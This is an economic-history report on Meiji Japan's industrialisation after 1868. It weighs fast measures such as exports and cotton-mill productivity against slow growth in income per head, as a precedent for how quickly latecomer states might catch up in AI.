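# Meiji Japan's industrial catch-up as a precedent for how fast latecomer states can catch up in AI

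## What Japan did after 1868, and how fast it caught up

During the Meiji period, the reign of Emperor Meiji from 1868 to 1912, Japan adopted the factories, railways, schools and weapons of the Western powers. By the First World War it was the only non-Western country to have industrialised. It is a standard example of a state that started far behind and caught up quickly, though economic historians dispute how fast the change was and what caused it. Governments outside the leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI) now want to know how long it would take them to catch up.

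In this report, a latecomer is a country that starts to adopt a technology after others already use it widely. The frontier is the most advanced technology, or the highest productivity, reached anywhere at a given time. Britain was at the frontier for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States was by the early twentieth. Catch-up is a narrowing of the gap between a latecomer and the frontier. A country can grow every year and still fall further behind if the leader grows faster. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new countries, and then through the firms and sectors within them. A country may have its first modern mill within a few years, but modern methods may take generations to reach most of its workplaces.

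### From the forced opening to the war with Russia

Until the 1850s the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government that had ruled since the 1600s, kept out most foreigners and foreign trade. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open to foreigners in 1854 and to trade with Western countries in 1858. The treaties that opened Japan also exempted Western residents from Japanese courts. Shogunate officials had seen Britain defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42 and feared that Japan would be next. In 1868 samurai from several domains, the territories of the feudal lords, overthrew the shogunate and formed a government in the emperor's name. Historians call this the Meiji Restoration.

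In 1871 the new government replaced the domains with prefectures under governors it appointed, which gave the country a single administration. The same year about a hundred leaders, officials and students left on the Iwakura Mission, a tour of the United States and Europe that lasted until 1873. Amatsu writes in *The Learning Process for State Leaders and the Ministry of Industry* that the travellers reckoned Britain had industrialised in only about fifty years, and Prussia and Russia in thirty to forty, which implied that Japan could do it too. In 1873 a tax on land value replaced the levy on the harvest and gave the government money for its programme, including the large-scale translation of Western technical books.

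At first the state tried to run modern industry itself. It took over the shogunate's shipyards and opened model factories for silk, wool and cotton, most of which lost money. In 1880 the government issued rules for selling its factories, but the terms were so strict that few sold. It scrapped those rules in 1884 and began to sell mines as well, and from then on private owners led industrial development outside the military industries. A boom in new manufacturing companies followed around 1886. Amatsu dates the establishment of factory production in light industry to about 1894–95, and the foundations of heavy industry to about 1904–05, after the Yahata steel works opened in 1901.

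Both dates coincide with wars. Japan defeated China in 1894–95, taking Taiwan and a large indemnity, and Russia, one of the European great powers, in 1904–05. The second victory did more than any trade figure to persuade foreigners that Japan had caught up, but it is poor evidence about the economy because a state can buy a modern fleet long before its industry can build one. Japan had bought most of its battleships from British yards.

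### The fast measures: exports and cotton mills

The evidence for a very quick catch-up comes largely from trade. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, found that manufactures made up around 25 percent of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend. Most exports were raw silk, tea and other primary products. The manufactured share then climbed steadily to about 60 percent by 1896 and stayed near that level until the Second World War. No other economy in their comparison went through a similar change between 1880 and 1910.

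This took 38 years counting from the opening to trade in 1858, 28 from the Restoration, and only 13 from the last flat year. The 13-year figure leaves out the preceding quarter-century of free trade, during which the mix of exports hardly changed.

The surge in Japan's export share was real, but it came from a small base. A share of exports shows the mix of what a country sells, not how much it sells. Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025), in *How did Japan catch-up with the West?*, put Japan's share of world manufactured exports at 1.6 percent in 1899 and 2.5 percent in 1913, when Britain still had 31.8 percent and Germany 19.9 percent. Meissner and Tang (2018), in *Upstart Industrialization and Exports*, found that between 1880 and 1910 Japanese exports also shifted from the leading industrial countries toward poorer Asian neighbours, where low Japanese wages mattered a good deal.

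Japan's first cotton-spinning mill began operating at Kagoshima in 1867. Around 1877 the government bought sets of machinery with 2,000 spindles each and passed them to local entrepreneurs, but almost all of these ventures failed. The mills were too small to run efficiently, were in remote places because they depended on water power, and had too few technicians to maintain the machines.

That last problem illustrates the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge, which much of the later argument depends on. Neither kind comes with the purchase of a machine. Codified knowledge is know-how written down so that a reader can use it without meeting its author. An American manual of 1851, for instance, covered everything in a cotton spinning mill from the dimensions of the building to the upkeep of each machine. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people hold in practice and pass on by working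 together. Juhász and colleagues give the example of a master spinner demonstrating a machine with hand movements that nobody, including the spinner, could fully write down.

Private investors founded the Osaka Cotton Spinning Company in 1882, gave up water power and ran the mill day and night. It did well and others copied it. According to Amatsu, Japan's output of cotton yarn passed its imports around 1888, and its yarn exports passed its imports around 1896. Weaving followed about ten years later. Counting from Japan's first spinning mill in the 1860s, the industry took roughly two decades to supply most of the home market and three to become a net exporter.

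By 1910 Japan's cotton mills seem to have reached the frontier. *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark 1987) compares cotton industries around the world using American government reports from around 1910. By Clark's figures, output per unit of capital in Japanese mills was 96 percent of the British level in spinning and 98 percent in weaving, compared with 79 and 66 percent in China. A unit of capital is one machine running for one hour, either a spindle making yarn of a standard fineness or a loom weaving plain cloth. The table rescales his figures so that Britain equals 100 and adds the number of machines each worker tended.

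| Around 1910 (Britain = 100) | Output per spindle-hour | Output per loom-hour | Machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Japan | 96 | 98 | 26 |
| China | 79 | 66 | 24 |
| United States | 92 | 85 | 146 (New England) |

Japan was ahead of the United States on both measures of machine output, even though American workers were by far the most productive in the industry. The figures therefore measure how well a mill kept its machinery running and are a poor guide to output per worker. Japan's machine output is still impressive, because the country had practically no such mills forty years earlier. Japanese mills used nearly four workers where a British mill used one, and multiplying the columns puts a Japanese worker's hourly output at about a quarter of a British worker's. Japanese owners also ran their machines for 6,526 hours a year, against 2,775 in England,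 so a spindle in Japan produced more than twice as much yarn a year as one in Lancashire.

### The slow measure: income per head

Japan's catch-up looks very different when measured by gross domestic product (GDP) per head, which is the economy's total output divided by its population. Broadberry and colleagues express Japan's GDP per head as a percentage of other countries'.

| Japan's GDP per head as a percentage of | United Kingdom | Western Europe (12 countries) | United States |
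|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 41.4 |
| 1890 | 29.1 | 44.3 | 34.4 |
| 1909 | 32.5 | 43.5 | 29.2 |
| 1925 | 41.7 | 54.3 | 34.2 |
| 1940 | 44.8 | 61.5 | 43.8 |
| 1955 | 35.2 | 44.1 | 25.4 |
| 1970 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 64.6 |

Japan's GDP per head slipped a little against Britain's up to 1890 and gained a little afterwards. Against Western Europe as a whole, it barely held its place until after 1909. Against the United States, it lost ground through almost the whole Meiji period, falling from 41.4 percent of the American level in 1874 to 29.2 percent in 1909. Japan's GDP per head rose by 45 percent between those years, but the American figure roughly doubled. The American comparison is harsh because the United States was itself overtaking Britain in these years, and Broadberry and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily. It is still useful because the United States was becoming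 the frontier economy.

The British column gives the kindest reading, so it makes a fair test of how fast the catch-up was going. Between 1890 and 1909 the ratio rose from 29.1 to 32.5 percent. Spread over 19 years, that is a relative gain of

ln(32.5 / 29.1) / 19 ≈ 0.0058,

or about 0.6 percent a year. At that pace the ratio would have reached 100 after another

ln(100 / 32.5) / 0.0058 ≈ 190 years,

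which is to say around the year 2100. In money the gap was still widening. Measured in 1990 international dollars, a unit that corrects for differences in prices between countries, British GDP per head exceeded Japan's by about 2,800 dollars in 1890 and about 3,000 in 1909.

This extrapolation is not a forecast, and the result is sensitive to the years chosen. If the calculation starts in 1874 instead of 1890, parity comes about 470 years after 1909. At the pace of 1909 to 1925, about 1.6 percent a year, Japan would have reached parity around 1980. The arithmetic does show that in 1909, when the Meiji period was nearly over and Japan's mills ran as well as Lancashire's, nothing in the national accounts pointed to parity within a lifetime.

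The newer estimates put Japan's GDP per head in 1874 at 1,013 dollars, a third higher than the 756 dollars estimated by Angus Maddison, the economist whose long-run series most comparisons used to rely on. Because the starting point is higher, growth in income per head from 1874 to 1909 falls from 72 percent on Maddison's numbers to 45 percent on the revised ones. Some of the older writing on the Meiji miracle therefore describes faster growth than later research supports. The early figures are still reconstructions, and an error of a few points either way would not be surprising, but Japan's catch-up with Britain would look rapid only if the error were much larger.

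Japan reached near-parity with Britain in 1970, at 90.2 percent of the British level, a little over a century after the Restoration. The Second World War had set it back to 35.2 percent in 1955, barely above its position relative to Britain in 1909, and it closed most of the remaining gap in the next fifteen years. In 1970 Japan was still at 64.6 percent of the United States level.

### How the mills could reach the frontier while the country did not

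Both sets of figures can be right because they cover different numbers of people. Suppose an industry employs 2 percent of a country's workers and produces 2 percent of its output. If its output per worker doubles overnight, national output rises by only 2 percent, so the average citizen is barely richer even though the industry has been transformed and may be exporting a great deal.

Broadberry and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of Japan's workers were in farming in 1890, compared with 16 percent in Britain. Exports came from a narrow part of the economy, so a handful of spinning towns were able to change what Japan shipped abroad within a decade, while most families went on growing rice.

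Japanese industry as a whole was also far behind the standard of the machinery in its best mills. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per worker in mining and manufacturing rose from 10.7 percent of the British level in 1890–91 to 20.8 percent in 1911. The ratio almost doubled in twenty years, which is rapid catch-up, but Japanese workers still produced only about a fifth as much as British workers. Clark's data imply a similar figure, about a quarter, for a cotton worker, and the agreement makes both estimates more credible because they rest on quite different evidence. Broadberry and colleagues also checked their method against a separate comparison of Japanese and British prices and output in 1935, and the results for industry differed by only about one percentage point.

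Transport, communications and utilities rose faster still, from 7.3 to 36.1 percent of British output per worker. Commerce and other services barely changed, going from 43.3 to 44.1 percent. The average for the whole economy rose only from 18.5 to 23.8 percent. By 1911 that average was lower than the figure for every sector except mining and manufacturing, because Japan had a far larger share of its workers on farms than Britain did, and farm workers in both countries added less value than factory workers.

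The growth of income per head therefore depended on how fast new technology spread within the country, which took much longer than setting up the first good mills. Farming still employed 53 percent of Japanese workers in 1920 and over 41 percent in 1955. By 1973 its share had fallen to 16 percent, and output per worker in mining and manufacturing had passed the British level.

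## The case that a determined state can catch up quickly

The optimistic reading of the Meiji record starts from the idea that being late has advantages. A latecomer can borrow technology that other countries have already paid to develop, and its government can step in where private firms lack the money or skill to use it. The classic version of this argument was based on European history. The best recent evidence for it from Japan covers only the state's campaign to make Western technical knowledge available in Japanese.

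### Gerschenkron and the advantages of backwardness

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, an essay first published in 1952, the Harvard economic historian Gerschenkron (1962) argued that in several important cases a backward country industrialised at a different speed from its predecessors and organised its industry differently. He thought Karl Marx was half right that industrial countries show less developed ones their own future.

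The further behind a country is, the more existing technology it can import, so its growth can come in a sudden spurt once it begins. Such a country is also short of capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs, which other writers treated as prerequisites for industry. Gerschenkron argued that countries found substitutes for them. English manufacturers could fund most of their expansion from their own profits. Germany started later and relied on big banks for capital. In Russia, which was even further behind, the state took the lead, building railways and making peasants bear much of the cost.

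Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, breaks the thesis into four hypotheses. First, the contrast between progress abroad and stagnation at home creates political pressure for new institutions. Second, the more backward the country, the more its government intervenes and restricts consumption to free money for investment. Third, a more backward country's industry tends toward large plants, producer goods such as machinery, and borrowed methods that need a lot of capital per worker. Fourth, farmers in such a country matter less as customers, so industry has to grow by raising its own productivity and selling to other industries.

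Gerschenkron developed these ideas by studying Russia, Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Bulgaria, and his student Henry Rosovsky applied them to Japan. In *Japanese Capital Formation*, Rosovsky (1959) measured how much of the country's investment came from central and local government. Excluding military spending, the public share averaged 44.9 percent over fifty years. Rosovsky noted that several poor countries trying to industrialise in the 1950s had similar shares, including Mexico and Burma at about 40 percent.

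The Japanese state was a very large investor, as the thesis implies. But the figure for state investment is a poor measure of industrial policy because it includes rebuilding after earthquakes and floods, which took up as much as 65 percent of the central government's construction spending around 1890.

Other predictions fit Japan less well. In a 1961 book, Rosovsky compared the thesis with the Japanese record and found that industrial labour was cheap, whereas Gerschenkron had expected it to be expensive. Japanese farms stayed small, and people went on buying traditional goods, which left more money for railways and modern industry. Cotton also fits the thesis poorly, since it is a consumer good and Japanese mills used far more workers per machine than British ones.

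Military industry fits Gerschenkron's picture more closely. Yamamura argued in *Success Illgotten?* that the government's militarism and its wars with China and Russia contributed significantly to Japan's technological progress. State arsenals, shipyards and factories adopted foreign methods and then spread them to the rest of industry.

A larger gap in Gerschenkron's thesis is that it describes what happens when a backward country industrialises, but most backward countries in 1870 did not, though they could have borrowed the same machines. Fishlow points out that failures had no central place in the theory. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) sets out a general model with a similar starting point, in which firms behind the frontier can adopt its techniques rapidly. One thing that slows them down is low absorptive capacity, meaning that their country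 lacks the skills and institutions to put foreign knowledge to use. If that is right, the question about Japan is how it acquired this capacity when others did not.

### Putting Western technology into Japanese

Juhász and colleagues propose that latecomers were held back by a lack of technical books in their own languages. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages for works on applied science, industry, technology, commerce and agriculture. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese was in much the same position as other languages outside Europe.

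Translating the books was hard because Japanese had no words for much of what was in them. A French reader could guess the meaning of "telegraph" from its Greek roots, but the same word spelled out in Japanese script would have meant nothing to a Japanese reader. Translators also had to agree on their new terms, or each book would have used a different vocabulary.

Soon after the American warships arrived, the shogunate began work on both problems by setting up an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile English-Japanese dictionaries. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that every literate Japanese person already knew. In 1866 Fukuzawa Yukichi, later one of the best-known government translators, coined *denshin* for the telegraph from the characters for "electric" and "message". The first dictionary came out in 1862 with a print run of 200. A much larger printing followed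 in 1866, and a new dictionary published in 1871 had two to three times as many words, including much technical jargon. Before the 1860s the Japanese language gained around 100 new words a year. The rate rose to about 500 during that decade and passed 1,000 after the 1871 dictionary.

The Kagoshima cotton mill shows how slow progress was without these tools. Shimazu Nariakira, the lord under whom the mill was planned, had an English book on cotton spinning, but his adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, read Dutch, not English. Translating the book into Dutch took a year, and the mill opened eleven years after Ishikawa's appointment.

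Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, since a rival could paraphrase one and sell it more cheaply. Economists call something like this a public good because many people can use it at once and whoever pays for it cannot easily keep others out. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 percent of the people they could identify who had translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885 were government employees.

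Japanese translators had translated 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and the total reached 608 by 1900. The stock of all technical books in Japanese, translated or not, doubled about every 44 years before 1860 and every eight years between 1870 and 1900. The National Diet Library holds 706 from 1880 or earlier and 2,823 from 1890 or earlier. The 1890 figure is higher than the 1870 total for any European language except English and French. By the end of the century, translations were therefore a minority of the technical books a Japanese manufacturer could read. The state's dictionaries and early translations probably mattered most because they enabled Japanese authors to write the rest.

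### Testing whether the books mattered

If technical books helped Japan industrialise, the industries that could learn the most from them should have grown fastest. Juhász and colleagues used English-language sources to measure how much each industry could learn. They did not use the number of translations for each industry, because the government may have translated most for the industries it already expected to succeed.

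They collected 460 technical books, most of them from the middle of the nineteenth century, and sorted them by industry. They also digitised summaries of every British patent issued between 1780 and 1852, roughly the period of the Industrial Revolution. They then counted the words and two-word phrases in each set of texts, giving less weight to those that appear everywhere, and compared the two with a standard measure of similarity:

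relevance of industry i = (P · Mᵢ) / (‖P‖ ‖Mᵢ‖)

Here P is the list of word weights in the patents and Mᵢ is the list for the industry's manuals. The result is 0 if the lists have no words in common and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, because spindles, rollers and steam engines appear in both its manuals and the patents. Lead, spices and charcoal all scored 0.01 or less.

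The study measures growth by exports because few countries kept good records of industrial output. It covers 93 industries in 37 regions at five-year intervals from 1880 to 1910. Where a region's own records were missing, it derives the region's exports from the import records of Japan, the United States, Belgium and Italy.

In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry whose relevance score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance between an industry and the average). Over 25 years, exports growing at 5 percent a year would rise a little more than threefold, while exports growing at 17 percent would rise about fiftyfold. Growth that fast is possible only from a tiny base, which most of Japan's modern industries had. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 19 points, and relevance accounts for only about 11 percent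 of the variation in growth among Japanese industries.

Juhász and colleagues also estimated that industries with a score one standard deviation higher had productivity growth 1.2 percentage points a year faster. They inferred productivity from trade patterns, using a model that separates an exporter's efficiency from demand in the countries it sells to. The result makes foreign demand a less likely explanation for the export boom, but it is not independent evidence, because both estimates come from trade data.

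The comparison with other countries is less clear-cut than the result for Japan. Juhász and colleagues conclude that Japan resembled the regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, the four languages with the most technical books. In other regions, exports grew about 7 points a year more slowly in industries where British technology was one standard deviation more relevant. The estimate for the regions that spoke those four languages was 7.8 points higher, which leaves a net effect of less than one point. That is much better than in the rest of the world, but far below Japan's 12 points. Juhász and colleagues attribute the difference to Japan's late start, which left it with more to learn.

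Their strongest evidence is the timing. They measured each Japanese industry's export growth from 1875 to a series of later years. Up to 1880, exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn from Britain, as they did in other poor countries. The relationship between how much an industry had to learn and how fast its exports grew turned positive around 1890, though it was still too weak to distinguish from chance. By 1895 it was strong and statistically significant, and it stayed positive through 1910.

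### Whether something else explains the timing

The main objection is that this is one country's history, and other things changed in Japan in the 1880s besides the number of technical books. The government began selling its factories in earnest in 1884, and private investors founded many manufacturing companies from about 1886. School enrolment also rose steeply during the decade. Any of these changes could have helped modern industry at about the same time as the books.

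Juhász and colleagues reply that the timing doesn't fit the best-known explanations. Japan opened to trade in 1858, and the government had carried out most of its major reforms by 1875. If free trade or the reforms had been enough, they argue, exports should have shifted gradually from then on, but they stood still until 1883 and then changed quickly. Anyone proposing a rival explanation would also have to explain why growth moved toward the industries that could use British technology after previously moving away from them.

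British patents from 1853 to 1879 give the same estimate for exports as the earlier ones, and American patents give 11 to 12 points. The result also holds after accounting for how much steam power each industry used, and when textiles, non-manufacturing industries or exports to Asia are excluded, so cotton yarn or cheap goods for China alone cannot explain it.

These replies deal well with the opening to trade and the early reforms, but less well with the other changes of the 1880s. A wave of new private companies would also have gone mainly into industries where British technology was most useful, even if their owners had learned about it from machinery salesmen and foreign engineers rather than from books. The relevance score measures how much an industry stood to gain from British technology, and Juhász and colleagues had a good reason to leave Japanese translations out of it. But without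 them, the test cannot distinguish books from other sources of the same knowledge.

Technical books and manufactured exports also rose more together than one after the other. Manufactures began to rise as a share of exports in 1884. If the number of technical books grew at a steady rate between 1880 and 1890, Japan had only about 1,200 of them by that year, well under half the 1890 figure.

There is some direct evidence that mills used the books. Several large spinning companies, including Osaka, set up training schools for their male workers, and the textbooks were mostly translations of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machinery. Codified knowledge was evidently reaching the factory floor, but here it came from the firm that sold the machines, so it is hard to separate the benefit of the translations from that of the equipment.

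The study gives good evidence that Japanese industry became able to absorb British technology sometime between the early 1880s and 1895. It makes a plausible but weaker case that books in Japanese were the main reason.

### Teachers, schools and the money to pay for them

The Japanese government knew that people could not learn tacit knowledge from books. One of the shogunate's purchasing agents had advised bringing home a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, with every ordinary machine it bought. The government eventually hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked 9,506 person-years, or about four years each. More than half of that time went to schools and colleges or to the ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other public works. English speakers accounted for 59 percent of the total person-years.

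Foreign staff were expensive. They took about 2 percent of all government spending in 1876, and in 1879 their cost equaled two-thirds of the public works budget. Sending Japanese people abroad was much cheaper. Study trips never took more than 0.2 percent of the budget in the 1870s, even though the government paid for many students besides those on the Iwakura Mission.

The government used foreigners partly to train their own replacements. In 1871 it founded the Imperial College of Engineering under Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer. Students learned in English from British manuals and spent long periods working in mines and companies. By the 1890s some cotton mills had college-trained engineers. A comparison by the economist Serguey Braguinsky, cited by Juhász and colleagues, found that these mills had more spindles, higher productivity and better returns than mills without an engineer.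 Some of that gap may exist because the mills that attracted engineers were already better.

Ordinary schooling grew more slowly at first. The government made elementary school compulsory in 1872, but many parents saw no use in it and kept their children at home.

| Share of children in elementary school | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 39.9% | 15.1% |
| 1879 | 58.2% | 22.6% |
| 1890 | 90.6% | 71.7% |

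The curriculum gave at least 40 percent of class time to scientific subjects. Juhász and colleagues conclude that most young Japanese men could have read a technical book by the 1880s, but their evidence is from later and includes army tests from 1909, when more than 90 percent of recruits in all but one prefecture could write a formal letter. Those recruits had started school in the 1890s. A man who was twenty in 1885 had been nine in 1874, when only two boys in five attended school. The readers who mattered in the 1880s were probably a smaller group of managers, technicians and engineers, and mass literacy is more likely to have helped later.

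All of this depended on tax revenue. Education alone took 11 percent of the budget in 1880. Government spending, adjusted for inflation, tripled between 1871 and 1874. The land tax of 1873, set at 3 percent of a plot's assessed value, helped to pay for this increase, as did the domains' revenues, which the government had taken over in 1871. By 1884 Japan was collecting about eight times as much tax per person as China. Juhász and colleagues calculate that paying for Japan's education programme alone would have left the Chinese government with almost nothing for anything else.

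Japan's leaders were willing to spend this much largely because they feared sharing China's fate, and most of the elite agreed that Japan had to modernise to stay independent. France had already sponsored translations of foreign technical works in the eighteenth century, and Chinese reformers did the same in the nineteenth, but Japan's effort was much larger and its government could pay for it.

### Korea and China copy the policy

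After the Second World War, two of Japan's neighbours adopted similar policies under leaders who had studied in Japan. Park Chung Hee, who took power in South Korea in 1961, had trained at the Japanese army's academy and admired the Meiji reformers. His government set up the Korea Institute of Science and Technology to find foreign technologies that companies needed and help the companies use them. The institute's budget was larger than Korean universities' total spending on science and engineering. The number of researchers in government institutes rose from 2,135 in 1965 to 5,628 in 1970.

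Zhou Enlai, who became China's premier in 1949, had spent two years in Japan as a young man. He called for specialised institutions to collect, summarise and publish scientific work from around the world. China had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s.

The Korean case fits the theory fairly well, since technical publishing and income per head both began to rise faster after Park took power. Juhász and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other, and Park's government was also supporting particular industries in other ways. Korean had fewer than 100 technical books in 1950, but many educated Koreans could also use the roughly 70,000 in Japanese, because Japan had ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945.

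China's link with the Meiji example is looser, because in the 1950s it translated mostly Russian works and its immediate model was the Soviet Union. The results were also very different. Income per head was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, and sustained growth began only after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the delay on the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's two disastrous political campaigns, and conclude that technical books are necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. China's experience supports only the claim that they are not sufficient, since the state published technical knowledge on a huge scale and growth still took decades to follow.

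## The case that Japan was exceptional and diffusion is slow

China in the 1950s was one of the latecomers whose governments worked hard to catch up but achieved little. Sceptics about the Meiji precedent think Japan was the exception. They argue that Japan was well prepared before 1868, that much of the progress credited to the state came from private firms and cheap labour, and that very few other countries managed anything similar.

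### What Japan had before 1868

Japan in the 1870s was poor compared with Britain but not with much of Europe. Broadberry and colleagues compared its income per head around 1870 with that of 14 countries on the edges of the continent. On Maddison's old figures, Japan ranked 13th of the 15, ahead of only Albania and Yugoslavia. The newer, higher estimates put it 7th, just above Portugal and ahead of Poland, Russia and Greece.

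Maddison worked backwards from income in 1990 using growth rates, so slower growth implies a higher starting income. For the years before 1885, he assumed that the economy had grown as fast as it did from 1885 to 1890. The newer series instead uses a reconstruction of output in 1874. That is a better method, but several countries' figures are close, and if the new figure for Japan were 5 percent too high, Japan would drop to 10th.

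In the same series, income per head rose from 675 dollars in 1721 to 1,013 in 1874, about 0.27 percent a year. Britain grew faster, so Japanese income per head fell from 46 percent of the British level to 26 percent over the same period.

Evidence on wages casts doubt on even this slow growth. In *The Labor-Intensive Path*, Kumon (2022) used 1,738 records of farm servants' terms of employment to measure how many "bare-bones baskets" a male labourer's yearly pay could buy. Each basket holds enough cheap food for one person at 2,100 calories a day, plus some cloth and lamp oil. Japanese farm wages generally bought two or three baskets a year, while English ones bought about seven. Japanese servants worked about 325 days a year, so a short working year does not explain the gap.

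Kumon concludes that the wages do not rule out growth before 1868 but limit where and when it could have happened. Farm output per head was stagnant over the long run, so any growth must have come from crafts, trade and services, for which the evidence is thin. The national accounts also show these activities expanding quickly between 1600 and 1721, when farm wages were falling steeply and villagers had less to spend. Wages understate most families' income, because up to 84 percent of households owned some land. Counting income from land, a median Japanese peasant around 1800 could afford 4.3 baskets, compared with 5.4 for an English one.

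Kumon's contracts are also evidence of a society used to paperwork. Many gave the wage, the length of service and the names of guarantors who had to repay the advance if the servant ran away. Villages kept population registers and were jointly responsible for their taxes. Meiji schooling also built on the village and temple schools of the Tokugawa period, which must account for much of the enrolment in 1874, so soon after the new school law.

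*Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) points out that Japan's central authorities had limited control over the country before 1868, and that the Chinese state reached much further into its own society. The Meiji leaders inherited capable villages and domains, but had to build a central state.

Japan's favorable conditions before 1868 probably made faster growth possible, but something after 1868 set it off. Income per head grew by about 1.1 percent a year between 1874 and 1909, four times the rate of the previous century and a half. At the old rate, it would have reached about 1,110 dollars in 1909 instead of 1,467.

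### Who built the cotton industry

Cotton spinning is the best-documented Meiji industry, and the government had little success promoting mills in it. It hoped to set up as many as 250 mills of 2,000 spindles each in cotton-growing districts, to help farmers and replace imported yarn, but it managed only about twenty. The mills were small and their water power was unreliable, but Braguinsky and Hounshell (2014) argue in *Spinning Tales About Japanese Cotton Spinning* that the main problem was the cotton. Japanese fibres were only about five-eighths of an inch long, too short for Western machinery to spin well. Ishikawa, the adviser from the Kagoshima mill, made matters worse by choosing a British supplier whose machines suited long American fibres.

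People in the industry knew this by 1884, when Arakawa Shinichiro, an engineer at the Ministry of Agriculture and Commerce, told a meeting of spinners not to use Japanese cotton in machines. Nobody acted on his advice for about five years. Braguinsky and Hounshell take this as proof that supplying the right knowledge is not enough, which counts against the argument that technical books were what Japan had been missing.

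The Osaka mill, which opened in 1883, took no government support. Its founder, Shibusawa Eiichi, raised the money from 95 shareholders and started with 10,500 steam-powered spindles, five times as many as a government model mill had. He also paid for Yamanobe Takeo, a 26-year-old family acquaintance, to study in England and work in a Lancashire mill. Yamanobe persuaded Platt Brothers to adapt its machines as far as possible to short fibres, and a veteran Platt engineer came to Osaka to install them. By 1887 the Osaka company produced almost half of Japan's machine-spun yarn, and it made about twice as much per hour of work as the other mills did on average.

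In *A Tale of Japanese Technological Diffusion in the Meiji Period* (1974), Saxonhouse argued that the best methods spread exceptionally fast among spinning firms, largely because competitors shared technical information through a spinners' association called Bōren. He found no statistically significant differences in practice between mills. Braguinsky and Hounshell object that failing to find a difference does not prove that the mills were alike. They agree that the technology spread quickly in the 1890s, but think Saxonhouse made it look too easy.

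Bōren had existed since 1882, but under government control it promoted the methods of two failing state mills. After the Osaka mill opened, almost six years passed before another new private mill was fully running. The government withdrew from the industry in 1886, and in 1888 independent producers took over Bōren with Yamanobe as chairman. They sent a mission to India to look for cotton with longer fibres. Indian cotton rose from 19 percent of the mills' supply in 1890 to 49 percent in 1892.

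Japan's yarn output nearly tripled in 1889 and grew more than tenfold over the following decade. Imports still made up over 80 percent of yarn consumption in 1888, so Amatsu's date for when domestic production overtook imports looks a little early.

Some firms bought the right machines but used them badly. Sixty firms left the industry between 1898 and 1911, and other firms or investors bought the mills of fifty of them. Kanegafuchi took over seven recently founded firms. Nearly all their equipment was much the same as that in Kanegafuchi's best mill, yet buyers complained that their yarn was coarse and uneven. Kanegafuchi's general manager, Mutō Sanji, traced most of the faults to simple errors and poor discipline, and put people he had trained himself in charge. Across the industry, mills produced about 7.5 percent more yarn from the same labour and machine time after a change of owner.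 Much of what the better firms passed on was tacit knowledge, which spread through takeovers over more than a decade.

Defenders of the state can answer that the private firms relied on engineers it had trained. Arakawa graduated from the Imperial College of Engineering, as did Saitō Tsunezō, who turned a struggling state-sponsored mill at Mie into the equal of Osaka in less than ten years. Another graduate, Kikuchi Kyōzō, served three leading companies at once. The cotton industry is therefore strong evidence against the Meiji state's founding of mills, but not against its training of engineers. It is hard to tell how much the government's withdrawal helped, because the mills switched to Indian cotton and a newer type of spinning machine within a few years of it.

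### Other industries, reforms and wages

Cotton could be a special case. *A Tale of Two SICs* (Tang 2013) compares manufacturing as a whole in Japan from 1885 to 1910 and in the United States from 1850 to 1910. Tang sorted both countries' industries into the same categories and measured how long each new industry took to appear in the official statistics, and how long it took to reach half a percent of all manufacturing capital. After adjusting for income and firm size, Tang found that new industries appeared no sooner in Japan than in the United States, and in some cases later, but that once they had appeared, they reached half a percent faster in Japan.

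The second result is fragile. When Tang raised the threshold to one percent, Japan's advantage disappeared. The categories are also broad enough to include both traditional workshops and modern factories. The Japanese records start 27 years after the country opened to trade, so counting from 1858 would make new industries look even slower to arrive. Tang's results fit what happened in cotton, where a long delay came before very fast growth.

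The government's institutional reforms are harder to judge, but bond prices give some indication of how foreign investors saw them. In *Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk*, Sussman and Yafeh (2000) tracked the price of Japanese government bonds in London from 1870 to 1914. A 1998 version of the study reported that the extra interest investors demanded for lending to Japan fell over the period. But most new institutions, such as the central bank and the constitution, brought no immediate response from investors. Adopting the gold standard lowered the extra interest significantly, and the victory over Russia improved Japan's ability to borrow.

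This shows that the reforms did not quickly win over lenders, but they may still have helped the economy. Investors in London may have known little about Japanese institutions, or may have expected a reform long before it became law. A school system or a central bank may also take decades to benefit the economy.

Low wages gave exporters a more direct advantage. In 1901, by Broadberry and colleagues' estimates, output per worker in Japanese industry was 16.6 percent of the British level, but real wages were only 11.1 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the relative cost of the labour in a given amount of output:

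11.1 / 16.6 ≈ 0.67.

A Japanese manufacturer therefore paid about a third less for labour per unit of output. The ratio stayed between 61 and 73 percent in every year that Broadberry and colleagues measured up to 1935. They conclude that Japan's export success depended on holding down wages as well as on raising productivity. They date its success in world textile markets to the interwar years, after the Meiji period.

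Cheap labour cannot have been enough, though. Japanese wages had been very low for centuries before anyone built a modern mill there. Chinese mills in 1910 also used many workers per machine, but by Clark's figures they got much less out of each machine than Japanese mills did. Low pay helped Japan sell abroad once its mills could run the machinery well.

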